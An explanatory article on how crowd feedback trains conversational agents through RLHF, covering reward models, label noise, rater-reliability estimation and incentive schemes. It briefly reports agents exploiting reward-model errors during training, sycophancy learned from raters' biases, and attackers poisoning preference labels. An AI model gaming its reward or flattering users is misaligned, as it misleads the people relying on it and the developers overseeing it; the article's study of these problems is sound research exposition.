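# Teaching conversational agents with feedback from crowds, and controlling its quality

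## How feedback from a crowd becomes training for a conversational agent

A conversational agent, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a computer program that answers people in ordinary language. It is built on a language model, a neural network that developers first train to predict the next word in a large body of text. This first stage gives the network fluency and a good deal of knowledge, but does not make it reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", a Meta model that had completed only the first stage produced George W. Bush's name, followed by rambling text about executive orders, gambling law and the calendar for 2009. A model with the further training gave only the name and the dates in office.

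Much of that further training uses people's judgements of answers as labels. The people who make these judgements are called raters. They usually form a crowd, meaning that there are many of them and the developer knows few of them but pools their separate judgements into one training signal. Developers use raters because nobody has managed to write a formula for a good answer and because, as Lambert notes, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

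### Who the raters are and what they supply

Some raters are crowd workers, whom developers hire through online platforms and pay by the task or the hour. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic had crowd workers hold open-ended conversations with a model and choose between two replies at each turn. The researchers mostly let the workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

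Contract raters get closer supervision. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT. They chose the contractors with a screening test, gave them detailed written instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Contract projects can also be very large. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recruited over 7,000 people in more than 80 countries through two vendors for *HelpSteer3*, an Nvidia project.

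Some feedback comes from unpaid volunteers. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports on a public effort in which more than 13,500 volunteers produced 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings. Feedback also comes from the agent's own users, who press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, choose between two answers on the screen, or simply continue typing.

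These groups differ in what they know as well as in what they earn. Ouyang and colleagues note that their contractors had not written most of the prompts, so a contractor could misjudge what the customer wanted. A user knows what she wanted, but has no instructions to follow and no obligation to give careful feedback.

Feedback comes in several forms. A demonstration is an answer that a person writes for the model to imitate. Ouyang and colleagues began with demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. A rating is a score for one answer. For *HelpSteer* (2023), an earlier Nvidia dataset, about 200 people in the United States scored answers on several attributes, using guidelines that defined every level of each scale. A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt the rater thinks is better. Some interfaces also let raters indicate how strongly they prefer an answer or mark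 a tie, though Lambert notes that developers often reduce the result to an A-or-B choice for training.

Written corrections provide more information but take more effort. Wang and colleagues asked one group of people to write two to ten sentences of criticism of an answer, and a separate group to edit the answer accordingly. In many early edits, the editors ignored the criticism and followed their own opinions. These edits shortened the answers by about 122 characters on average, which the researchers attributed partly to deleting being easier than writing.

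Implicit feedback is what developers infer from users' next actions, without asking for a rating. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for it in chat logs because asking users directly can disrupt the conversation. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, sort this feedback into five types: repeating or rephrasing the request, pointing out a mistake and correcting it, pointing one out without correcting it, asking for clarification, and praise. Much of this feedback applies only to the user who gave it. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan has not shown that the first recipe was bad for everyone else. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model pick out the feedback that should apply to all users with the same question, it kept 47.9%.

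Lambert writes that by 2026 models had largely taken over writing demonstrations from people, because they produce better answers at scale than most human writers. Academic studies find machine-made preference labels comparable to human ones, but the leading laboratories still treat human labels as a competitive advantage. Preference labels also have the most developed theory of any form of feedback described here.

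### From one click to a changed model

Suppose a user asks whether cooked rice keeps in the freezer. The model drafts two answers. Answer A gives correct advice in two sentences, and answer B buries the same advice in six paragraphs. A rater chooses A. The developer stores the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer, but usually not the rater's reason. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) did require annotators to justify each choice in a sentence or two.

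Developers can collect more feedback on each prompt. *HelpSteer3-Preference* collected three to five independent judgements per pair, averaged the three that agreed most, and discarded the pair if even those three differed widely. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank four to nine answers at once, which gave up to 36 pairs per ranking.

Next the developer trains a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer. The usual recipe takes a language model and swaps its last layer, which picks the next word, for one that outputs a single number, the reward *r*. To connect rewards with clicks, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical formula for paired comparisons:

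$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a gap of 2.20 in A's favour gives 90%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding 100 to every reward doesn't change it, and a reward of 7 has no meaning by itself.

Training then minimises a loss, a number that is large when the reward model's prediction fits the click badly:

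$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

Each click pushes the gap between the two answers' rewards towards the chosen answer, and the size of the push equals the probability that the reward model had given to the other answer. At a gap of zero, every push is 0.5. At a gap of 2.20 in favour of A, the model gives A a probability of 0.9, so a click for A pushes the gap up by only 0.1, while a click for B pushes it back by 0.9. If nine raters in ten click A, the pushes balance at this gap, because nine pushes of 0.1 equal one of 0.9. The learned gap therefore settles at the logarithm of the odds that a rater clicks A, which here is ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20.

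In practice, most pairs get only a handful of labels, and the reward model has to generalise from them to similar pairs. The click also doesn't record which feature of A the rater liked. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, explains that the reward stands for whatever aspects of the answer the rater was using. If raters favour brevity or a confident tone, answers with those features will get a higher reward.

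The last stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The agent writes answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the agent so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No person looks at these answers. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts for this stage without a single human label on them; the contractors' earlier clicks did all their work through the reward model. In symbols, the algorithm looks for the agent π that maximises

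$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}})$$

where the second term measures how far the agent's choice of words has drifted from its starting point, and β sets the price of drifting.

The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates people's judgments, and an agent trained hard enough against it will exploit its mistakes. Bai and colleagues measured this by splitting their preference data in half and training a separate reward model on each half. They then trained agents against the first model and scored them with the second. The two models' scores rose together for about 150,000 training samples. After that, the first model's scores were higher than the second's, so part of the apparent progress came from quirks of the first model rather than from the crowd's preferences.

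Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model trained with the penalty to those of the original GPT-3, though InstructGPT had only 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and GPT-3 had 175 billion. Bai and colleagues repeated the whole process, having crowd workers evaluate each new agent and retraining roughly every week.

Some newer methods, the best known being direct preference optimisation (DPO), skip the separate reward model and train the agent directly on the preference pairs. Most are based on the same Bradley–Terry formula, so wrong labels affect them in much the same way.

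### What wrong labels do to the lesson

In the rice question, 90% of careful raters prefer A. If 20% of all labels flip at random, the share of labels for A falls to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. This would happen if two in five raters tossed a coin, since a coin picks the wrong answer half the time. The gap that fits a 74 to 26 split is ln(0.74/0.26), or 1.05, compared with 2.20 without the flips.

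Noisy labels still train the agent to favour A, but less strongly. If the agent reached the exact optimum of the RLHF objective with β set to 1, careful labels would multiply its odds of giving A rather than B by 9, and noisy labels would multiply them by 2.8. The developer also needs roughly 2.8 times as many noisy labels to be equally sure that A is the favourite.

The next example replaces the raters who choose at random with raters who share a habit. They supply 20% of the labels and always choose the longer answer, which here is B. The table shows the learned gap at different levels of agreement among careful raters. A negative number means that the reward model scores B higher.

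| Careful raters who prefer A | Gap from careful labels only | Gap with 20% random flips | Gap with 20% of labels always for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.41 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.12 | −0.24 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.05 | 0.94 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 1.35 | 1.34 |

Random labeling errors and a shared preference for longer responses are almost impossible to tell apart when one response in a pair is clearly better. When the responses are close in quality, random errors leave their order unchanged, but the shared preference reverses it. Random errors weaken the training signal, whereas the shared preference teaches the agent that length is good. Collecting more labels helps with random errors, but it doesn't correct the shared preference and only makes the developer more certain of a wrong estimate of the difference in quality.

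Random flips also limit the gap in the bottom row. When a fifth of the labels are flipped, the gap cannot exceed ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, even if careful raters all agree, so a disastrous answer looks only slightly worse than a mediocre one.

Experiments broadly agree with the arithmetic. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) describes tests in which researchers randomly flipped preference labels in several datasets. The reward models' accuracy held up until the noise became substantial, as expected if noise shrinks the gaps but seldom changes their sign. To explain the result, the researchers examined the reward models' confidence. Models trained on HH-RLHF, the public release of Anthropic's crowd-worker data, made less certain predictions, perhaps because those labels were noisier to begin with.

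Real mistakes are less evenly spread. The method in *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) assumes that the chance of a flip depends on the content and on how the two answers relate. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) offers some support for this. It reports that the fifth of pairs with the weakest measured preference harmed a reward model, and that flipping the labels on those pairs improved it. Uniform flipping is therefore a fairly easy test. Errors concentrated in one type of question can behave like those in the right-hand column of the table, even though they are unintentional.

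### Five sources of bad or conflicting labels

Carelessness is the simplest problem with crowd feedback. A hurried worker clicks without reading or always chooses the left-hand answer. If the two answers appear in random order, both habits mostly add random noise.

Lack of skill does more harm to the reward model because raters may make the same mistake. Conscientious raters who cannot follow a piece of code, for example, may all pick the answer that reads better. Wang and colleagues therefore required raters on their scientific and coding tasks to have relevant degrees or software-engineering experience.

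Raters can disagree without either being wrong. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual judgements in two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and found raters on opposite sides in about 39% and 24% of pairs, respectively. The researchers then read samples of these conflicts and assigned causes, often several to one pair. Different preferences about answer length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref conflicts and 44% of the HelpSteer2 ones. Unclear prompts contributed to about a fifth, and factual errors or other defects in the answers to only 14% and 24%. These percentages are approximate, because the causes are the researchers' own interpretations and three of them who independently labelled the same examples agreed only moderately. Even so, the labels would have to be very inaccurate for careless rating to be the main cause of the conflicts.

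A shared bias is a preference that many raters have and the developer does not want. Lambert lists several that appear in preference data: preferences for long answers, certain formatting, a good opening line, and agreement with the user's existing beliefs. The last contributes to sycophancy, in which an agent tells people what they like to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

Finally, some people give misleading feedback on purpose. They may be trolls amusing themselves, or they may want to poison the training data so that the agent learns something specific. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) distinguishes such attacks from ordinary noise because an attacker chooses which labels to flip. It reviews one earlier result that an attacker who injects new preference data may need a lot of it, and another that flipping a small, well-chosen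 subset of existing labels can be enough.

Researchers cannot tell from a single odd label which of the five produced it, and they differ on what to presume. Wang and colleagues looked at early cases in which one person disagreed with four others, judged that the dissenter tended to be mistaken, and kept only the three judgements closest to one another. Zhang and colleagues object to treating dissent as noise, though several Nvidia researchers worked on both papers. The two positions can be reconciled because they suit different kinds of disagreement. A rater who finds fault with an answer that four others call perfect may well have misread it, while a two-against-two split over length probably reflects taste.

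Discarding disagreement among raters has drawbacks. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favoured one answer about as decisively when raters were divided as when they agreed. This happened even when the models were trained on every individual label, although the Bradley–Terry formula alone would predict a gap near zero between the two answers' scores for an even split. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a study of text summaries, found that training a reward model on pairs with a range of agreement levels led to better results, contrary to the view that more agreement is always better.

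Preference data doesn't come with known correct answers, so any estimate of how many labels are wrong depends on an assumption about what the right ones would have been. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 38.97% of the labels in HH-RLHF are noisy, but this doesn't show that annotators were careless on 39% of them.

### Agreement, and agreement corrected for chance

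The usual check on a crowd is inter-rater agreement: how often two raters give the same item the same label. The raw percentage flatters them, because two people tossing coins over A and B will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. For two-way choices in which both options come up equally often, *p*ₑ is 0.5, so a raw agreement of 70% gives a kappa of (0.7 − 0.5)/0.5, or 0.4. This means the raters achieved 40% of the possible improvement over chance. The correction is larger when one label dominates. If raters mark 90% of answers as harmless and 10% as harmful, chance agreement is 82%, and a raw agreement of 85% gives a kappa of only about 0.17.

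Ouyang and colleagues report that the contractors OpenAI chose with a screening test agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which would be a kappa of about 0.45 if one treats their comparisons as balanced two-way choices. A second group, from the same vendors but unscreened, agreed more often, 77.3% of the time, which is a reason not to read agreement as a direct measure of quality. Zhang and colleagues report kappas of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, weighted so that large disagreements count more than small ones.

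A low kappa can reflect labeling errors or real disagreement among raters, and kappa alone doesn't show which. In the rice example, two careful raters agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), for a kappa of 0.64 if the screen shuffles the sides. With 20% of labels flipped, they agree 62% of the time, and kappa drops to 0.23. A crowd of careful raters whose real opinions split 74 to 26 would also produce a kappa of 0.23. Telling the two cases apart requires repeated observations of the same raters, which statistical methods can use to estimate each rater's reliability.

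A high kappa can also mislead. If every rater always picks the longer answer, kappa is 1, and the reward model learns to score longer answers higher. Kappa measures only how much raters agree with each other, so detecting a bias they all share requires an outside standard, such as gold questions, which are tasks with known answers that the developer mixes in without telling the raters.

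## Mathematical models of unreliable and self-interested raters

### Majority vote

A developer can get a decent label from mediocre raters by asking several and taking the majority answer. Suppose each rater is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. With three raters, the majority is correct when all three are right (0.7³ = 0.343) or exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441), for a total probability of 78%. This rises to 84% with five raters and 92% with eleven. If each rater is right only 40% of the time, adding raters lowers the majority's accuracy, to 35% with three and 32% with five.

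These gains depend on raters making independent errors. Suppose that every rater wrongly prefers a long but worse answer on a fifth of the pairs, and that each rater is right 87.5% of the time on the rest. Each rater is still right 70% of the time overall, but three raters together reach only 77% and five reach 79%. Adding more raters cannot raise accuracy above 80%.

*Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (Snow, O'Connor and colleagues, 2008) reports an early test of whether cheap labels could replace expert ones. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, provided ten labels per item on five language tasks, and all 21,690 labels cost $25.82. One task was to rate the emotions in news headlines on numerical scales. Single workers matched the experts less closely than the experts matched one another (an average correlation of 0.43 against 0.58), but the average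 of four workers' ratings did as well as one expert's. The number of workers needed ranged from two for anger to nine for surprise, and even ten fell slightly short for fear.

In another task, workers chose which sense of the word "president" a passage used. The majority of ten workers disagreed with the experts' label on only one of 177 passages, by nine votes to one, and when Snow and colleagues checked it, they found that the experts were wrong. Tasks like this have a right answer that most readers can see, so majority vote suits them better than it suits a choice between two chat replies.

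Buying ten labels for every item is wasteful if most items are easy. In *Get Another Label?*, Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008) studied which items should get extra labels and how to use the remaining uncertainty in training. By the arithmetic above, if raters are right 70% of the time and both answers are equally likely beforehand, a 3–0 vote is right 93% of the time and a 2–1 vote only 70%, so money for extra labels should be spent on the 2–1 items first.

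### Estimating the raters and the answers together

Majority vote gives every rater equal weight. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate which raters deserve more weight when nobody knows the right answers. The developer could easily estimate the raters' accuracy from the answers, or the answers from the raters' accuracy, so she starts with a guess at the answers, uses it to score the raters, uses the scores to improve the guess, and repeats.

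The score for each rater is a confusion matrix, a small table that gives, for each true answer, how often the rater chooses each label. For a choice between A and B it has four entries. Writing $C^{(j)}_{tk}$ for the probability that rater *j* gives label *k* when the truth is *t*, and $\pi_t$ for the share of items whose truth is *t*, the two alternating steps are these:

1. Given the matrices, compute the probability $\gamma_t$ of each possible truth for each item. It is proportional to $\pi_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,y_j}$, where $y_j$ is the label that rater *j* gave.
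2. Given those probabilities, recompute each matrix. The new $C^{(j)}_{tk}$ is the share of items with truth *t* on which rater *j* answered *k*, with each item counted in proportion to its $\gamma_t$. The new $\pi_t$ is the average of $\gamma_t$ over all items.

A small example can be worked by hand. Three raters, Ana, Ben and Cy, have each judged the same 20 pairs of answers.

| Votes | Pairs with a majority for A | Pairs with a majority for B |
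|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 5 | 5 |
| Only Ana dissents | 1 | 1 |
| Only Ben dissents | 2 | 2 |
| Only Cy dissents | 2 | 2 |

The developer starts by treating the majority answer as the truth. Ana matched the majority on 9 of the 10 A-pairs and 9 of the 10 B-pairs, so both rows of her matrix have 0.9 for the correct label and 0.1 for the wrong one. The rows for Ben and Cy have 0.8 and 0.2.

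On one pair, Ana said A while Ben and Cy said B. If the truth is A, the probability of those three votes, multiplied by the even prior, is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.018. If the truth is B, it is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.032. The probability of A is therefore 0.018/(0.018 + 0.032), or 36%. Majority vote had treated B as certain, but after one round its probability is 64%.

In the second round this pair counts as 0.36 of an A-pair and 0.64 of a B-pair when the developer recomputes the matrices. The probability that Ana was right rises to 45%, then 49%, and passes 50% in the fourth round. The estimates finally settle with Ana at 95% accuracy, Ben and Cy at 72% each, and a 72% chance that Ana was right and the majority was wrong. The pattern of agreement explains the reversal. Ben and Cy each agree with Ana on 14 pairs but with each other on only 12, which is what one would expect from one good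 rater and two weaker ones. (With 20 pairs these numbers would be very shaky in practice. The method needs many labels from each rater.)

### How much one vote should count

When a rater is equally accurate on both kinds of item, the formula in step 1 amounts to a weighted vote, in which a rater with accuracy *p* gets the weight

$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. One rater at 90% therefore outvotes five at 60%, but not six. A spammer, whose answers carry no information about the item, gets a weight of zero. A rater who is right only 10% of the time gets −2.20, so a vote for A from that rater counts as strong evidence for B.

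The full matrix can be more informative than a single accuracy figure because it gives each label its own weight. If a rater labels 95% of harmless answers as harmless but also gives that label to half of the harmful ones, his "harmless" is weak evidence, with a weight of ln(0.95/0.50) = 0.64. His "harmful" has a weight of ln(0.50/0.05) = 2.30, because he rarely applies it to harmless answers.

Snow and colleagues tested weights of this kind, but estimated the matrices from expert-labelled examples instead of alternating. Compared with a simple majority vote, the weights raised accuracy by an average of 4.0% on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and by 3.4% on putting events in order. They had good reason to expect a gain, since a few workers had done much of the labelling and the workers' accuracy varied widely.

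Without expert labels, it is impossible to tell from the votes alone, however many there are, whether the raters are mostly right or mostly wrong. Swapping every true answer for its opposite and replacing every rater's accuracy *p* with 1 − *p* leaves the probability of the observed votes unchanged. In the example, accuracies of 5% for Ana and 28% for Ben and Cy fit the votes as well as the 95% and 72% that the method reported. The method reported the higher figures only because it started from the majority answer, which in effect assumes that most raters are better than chance.

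If most raters are worse than chance, that starting point leads to the wrong solution. This could happen on coding questions where the buggy version looks tidier. The method would then give high weights to the raters who chose the buggy code because it looked tidy, and negative weights to the few who ran the code. A handful of gold questions would reveal the reversal.

Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, used a game's points as an outside standard for estimating trainers' accuracy. They trained an agent to play a small version of Pac-Man with feedback from eight simulated trainers, whose accuracy ranged from 20% to 90% and who commented on a fifth of its moves. The points gave independent evidence about which moves were good. The estimates of all eight trainers' accuracy converged on the true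 values, and a trainer who was right 20% of the time was about as useful as one who was right 80% of the time. When they instead assumed that every trainer was 80% accurate, inaccurate trainers badly damaged learning. Conversations have no score equivalent to Pac-Man's points, and simulated trainers make their mistakes independently, which real people may not.

Dependence between raters harms Dawid and Skene's method as much as it harms majority vote. Suppose Ana is always right, while Ben and Cy always choose the longer answer, which is better in 70% of pairs. Because Ben and Cy always agree, the method will estimate their accuracy at 100% and Ana's at 70%, and will always take the longer answer as the truth. Albert and Dodd, in a 2004 review that Snow and colleagues cite, found various shortcomings in models of this family and argued for obtaining a gold standard instead.

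### Preference labels

Dawid and Skene's model treats every item as a separate puzzle. Comparisons have more structure than that, because an answer that beats a strong rival is probably strong itself. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, combined this idea with rater reliability in a model they called Crowd-BT. It extends the Bradley–Terry formula:

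$$P(\text{rater } j \text{ picks } A) = \eta_j\,\sigma(r_A - r_B) + (1-\eta_j)\,\sigma(r_B - r_A)$$

The new parameter η is the rater's reliability. When η = 1, the formula reduces to the ordinary one. When η = 0.5, the rater picks either answer with equal probability, and when η = 0, the rater reports the opposite of the truth.

In the rice question from the previous section, flipping 20% of labels at random cut A's share from 90% to 74% and the learned gap from 2.20 to 1.05. The model gives the same 74% for a rater with η = 0.8 (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). A developer who knows η can therefore work backwards from 74% to 90% and recover the original gap.

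She can't learn η from this pair alone, since careful raters with a real gap of 1.05 would also split 74 to 26, but she can learn it from the rater's labels on many pairs with different gaps. A rater with η = 0.8 will pick the worse answer in about a fifth of even the most lopsided comparisons, while a careful rater will be unsure only when the answers are close. However, Crowd-BT has the same mirror image as Dawid and Skene's model, since reversing the sign of every reward and replacing every η with 1 − η changes none of the probabilities.

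In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) applied Dawid and Skene's method to training language models, an approach they call reliability-guided preference optimisation. Each rater gets a three-by-three matrix whose rows and columns stand for preferring one answer, preferring the other, and a tie. Once the two steps converge, the researchers drop the pairs whose most probable true label is a tie and train on the rest.

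They also make the training loss depend on how far reliable raters agreed. Each rater's reliability score is the average of the three correct-label entries in his matrix. The researchers use these scores to weight the votes for each side, compute the entropy *H* of the weighted split (0 for a unanimous vote, 1 for an even one), and multiply the pair's loss by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tanh\frac{1-H}{\lambda} + 1\right)$$

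With λ set to 1 and equally reliable raters, a unanimous pair gets a multiplier of 0.88 and a 3–2 pair gets 0.51. The unanimous pair counts about 1.7 times as much, whereas ordinary training on majority labels weights them equally. This second use of reliability is cruder than the log-odds weights, because a guesser with a score of one third still gets positive weight in the multiplier.

Huang and colleagues tested the method with two base models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, three training algorithms and two datasets, and compared it with plain pooling of the raters' votes. Of 36 benchmark scores, 32 rose and 4 fell, and they marked 15 of the increases as statistically significant. For the Llama model trained with direct preference optimisation on MultiPref, a dataset with 227 raters, the win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. Most of the benefit came from the Dawid–Skene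 step. Without that step, the multiplier scored 42.5%, lower than plain pooling.

Part of the gain may come from discarding doubtful pairs. The method classed 29% of the MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% under plain pooling. When the researchers instead removed the pairs that raters had said they were least confident about, the Arena-Hard win rate rose to 45.2%, about half of the method's gain, but one of the other two scores fell slightly. Both benchmarks use automatic judges, so the experiment didn't directly test whether people would prefer the resulting answers.

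Most raters on MultiPref had reliability scores between 0.5 and 0.8, and a tail fell below 0.4. Huang and colleagues found that the tail was mostly people who had labelled very few pairs, so their low scores reflected a lack of data. A developer who dismissed raters for low scores would mainly be dismissing newcomers. The matrix also has no term for a pair's difficulty, so raters with harder pairs should tend to score lower, although the researchers write that the scores don't unfairly penalise raters who happened to get ambiguous pairs.

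A more basic assumption is that each pair has one true preference. Huang and colleagues describe this preference as a statistical summary of diverse judgements and say they don't mean to force a single correct answer. But the model still gives the same low score to a careless rater and to a careful one with minority tastes, which matters if disagreement carries information.

### What a flagged label proves

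The methods described so far need several labels per pair or a record of who gave each label. The public HH-RLHF files have only one choice per pair and don't identify the raters. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* nevertheless estimates that about 39% of the dataset's labels are noisy.

The 39% figure comes from Cleanlab, an open-source tool that compares each label with a model's prediction and flags labels that fit the prediction badly. It flagged 125,334 of 321,600 samples. Each sample is a prompt with a single answer rather than a pair of answers, so the figure is not the share of comparisons in which raters chose the worse answer. The researchers describe the flagged samples as only potentially noisy and report no human check of the flags.

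Judging answers one at a time can flag many labels even when raters make no mistakes. Suppose a model knows the exact quality of every answer, and the two answers in a pair are of unrelated quality. In a quarter of pairs both answers are below average, and the rater still has to choose one. In another quarter both are above average, and the rater still has to reject one. The model, seeing each answer alone, will contradict one of the two labels ("chosen" or "rejected") in each of these pairs, or 25% of all labels.

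The rates for the other datasets in the study fit this explanation. Cleanlab flagged 48% of the samples in SHP, which, like HH-RLHF, consists of comparisons. It flagged only 1% to 6% in HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, for which the researchers used scores on a scale. Genuine errors may well be more common in HH-RLHF than in HelpSteer, but the size of the difference can't be determined from these flags.

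A flag is a reasonable sign of where to look. It marks a label that is out of line with the labels on similar answers, which can happen because the rater slipped, the model is wrong, or the rater noticed something unusual about this answer. The study's training method also compares neighbours, leaving out the samples whose labels conflict most with those of similar texts. To test it, the researchers deliberately flipped labels in the three datasets with few flags, and the method reduced a reward model's squared error on HelpSteer from 0.083 to 0.063. They acknowledge that it may struggle when errors follow a pattern that looks like a real preference. A crowd's taste for long answers is such a pattern, since it would affect all the labels on neighbouring answers in the same way.

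What a developer can estimate therefore depends on what she recorded:

| Records | What she can estimate | What she has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Several labels per pair, raters identified | Each rater's reliability and each pair's probable answer | Errors are independent and most raters beat chance |
| Several labels per pair, raters unknown | The raters' average reliability | As above, and all raters are equally good |
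| One label per pair, raters identified | How well each rater fits a reward model trained on everyone | The reward model has learned the truth from the crowd |
| One label per pair, raters unknown | Which labels conflict with those on similar answers | Similar answers deserve similar scores, and errors follow no pattern |

Two raters of accuracy *p* who make errors independently agree with probability *a* = *p*² + (1 − *p*)², so *p* = (1 + √(2*a* − 1))/2. The screened InstructGPT contractors agreed 72.6% of the time, which would make each of them right 84% of the time if every pair of responses had a correct answer. If the raters shared a bias, they would agree more often and the formula would overestimate their accuracy.

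### Paying raters when nobody knows the answers

Estimating reliability after the fact doesn't give raters a reason to work carefully. A developer could pay for correct answers to gold questions, but these cost money to write and cover only a few items. Peer prediction is a family of payment rules that instead base a rater's pay on how their answers compare with those of other raters.

Paying for simple agreement would be a mistake, since everyone could press the left-hand button and collect the full amount. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, proposed a correction. Two raters judge one task in common, and each also judges another task that the other doesn't see. Their score is

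$$\mathbf{1}[\text{same answer on the shared task}] - \mathbf{1}[\text{same answer on the two different tasks}]$$

where each bracket counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The subtraction removes the agreement that two raters would reach without looking at the question. On average the score equals the numerator of Cohen's kappa.

If each side of a two-way choice is correct half the time, and honest raters are right 80% of the time with independent errors, then two honest raters on a shared task are both right with probability 0.64 and both wrong with probability 0.04. They therefore agree 68% of the time on a shared task, compared with 50% on different tasks. Their expected score is the difference, 0.18. The table compares this with the expected score if all raters adopt some other strategy.

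| What all the raters do | Agreement on a shared task | Agreement across different tasks | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge honestly at 80% accuracy | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Always press the left-hand button | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Always choose the longer answer | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Copy the same AI model | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that full effort and honest reporting form an equilibrium, meaning that no rater gains by being the only one to deviate, and that no other equilibrium pays more. The first three rows illustrate this. If judging a pair takes effort worth two cents, the developer has to pay more than 11 cents per point (0.02/0.18) for honest work to leave a rater better off than idle clicking.

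The proof does not cover the last two rows, because it requires that only the right answer connect the raters' judgements. When everyone can consult the same AI model, its answers also connect their judgements. Those answers vary from task to task, so the subtraction removes only half a point, and raters who copy the model earn as much as perfectly accurate raters would. This is true however bad the model is, provided it picks each side about equally often.

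Raters can all end up copying the AI model without conspiring. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time, and the raters judge honestly and are right 80% of the time. If one rater starts copying the model, she will agree with a peer 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time, and her expected score will rise from 0.18 to 0.24. Once the others are copying too, she can expect at most 0.24 if she judges honestly and 0.50 if she copies.

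If raters all copy their answers from the same AI model, the developer loses the benefit of having a crowd. Five independent raters who are each right 80% of the time give a correct majority 94% of the time. Five raters who copy a model that is right 90% of the time give a correct majority only 90% of the time, and they are unanimously wrong on the other 10%. Inter-rater agreement, kappa and Dawid and Skene's method would all make this crowd look flawless, because they use agreement between raters as evidence of quality. A gold question can expose the copying only if the AI model gets it wrong. How much this matters in practice depends on how many raters use AI, which surveys and experiments would have to measure.

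### Raters who want to steer the agent

Some raters care more about what the agent learns than about their pay. A rater with strong political views might label answers to push the agent towards those views, even when she understands the question and has read both answers carefully.

Ordinary training on preferences rewards this kind of exaggeration. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier result by Siththaranjan and colleagues that standard RLHF implicitly combines raters' preferences by the Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option one point for every option a rater ranks below it. Suppose three raters rank three answers B, A, C from best to worst, and two rank them A, B, C. B beats A by 8 points to 7. If the two raters who prefer A falsely rank B last, B drops to 6 points and A wins with 7.

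Kleine Buening and colleagues model each rater's reward as a weighted sum of known features of an answer. They look for the agent that gives the raters the highest average reward. A method is strategyproof if no rater can get an outcome she likes better by labelling according to false weights, whatever the others do.

One of their examples has two raters and two features, which could be directness and warmth. The first rater values only directness and the second only warmth. The agent can adopt style *a*, with half a unit of each, or style *b*, with three quarters of a unit of directness and no warmth. If both raters label honestly, *a* wins with a total of 1 against 0.75. If the first rater instead labels as though she disliked warmth as much as she likes directness, this cancels the second rater's preference for warmth, and *b* wins by 0.75 to 0.5. The first rater gains a quarter of a unit,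 the second loses half a unit, and their average falls from 0.5 to 0.375.

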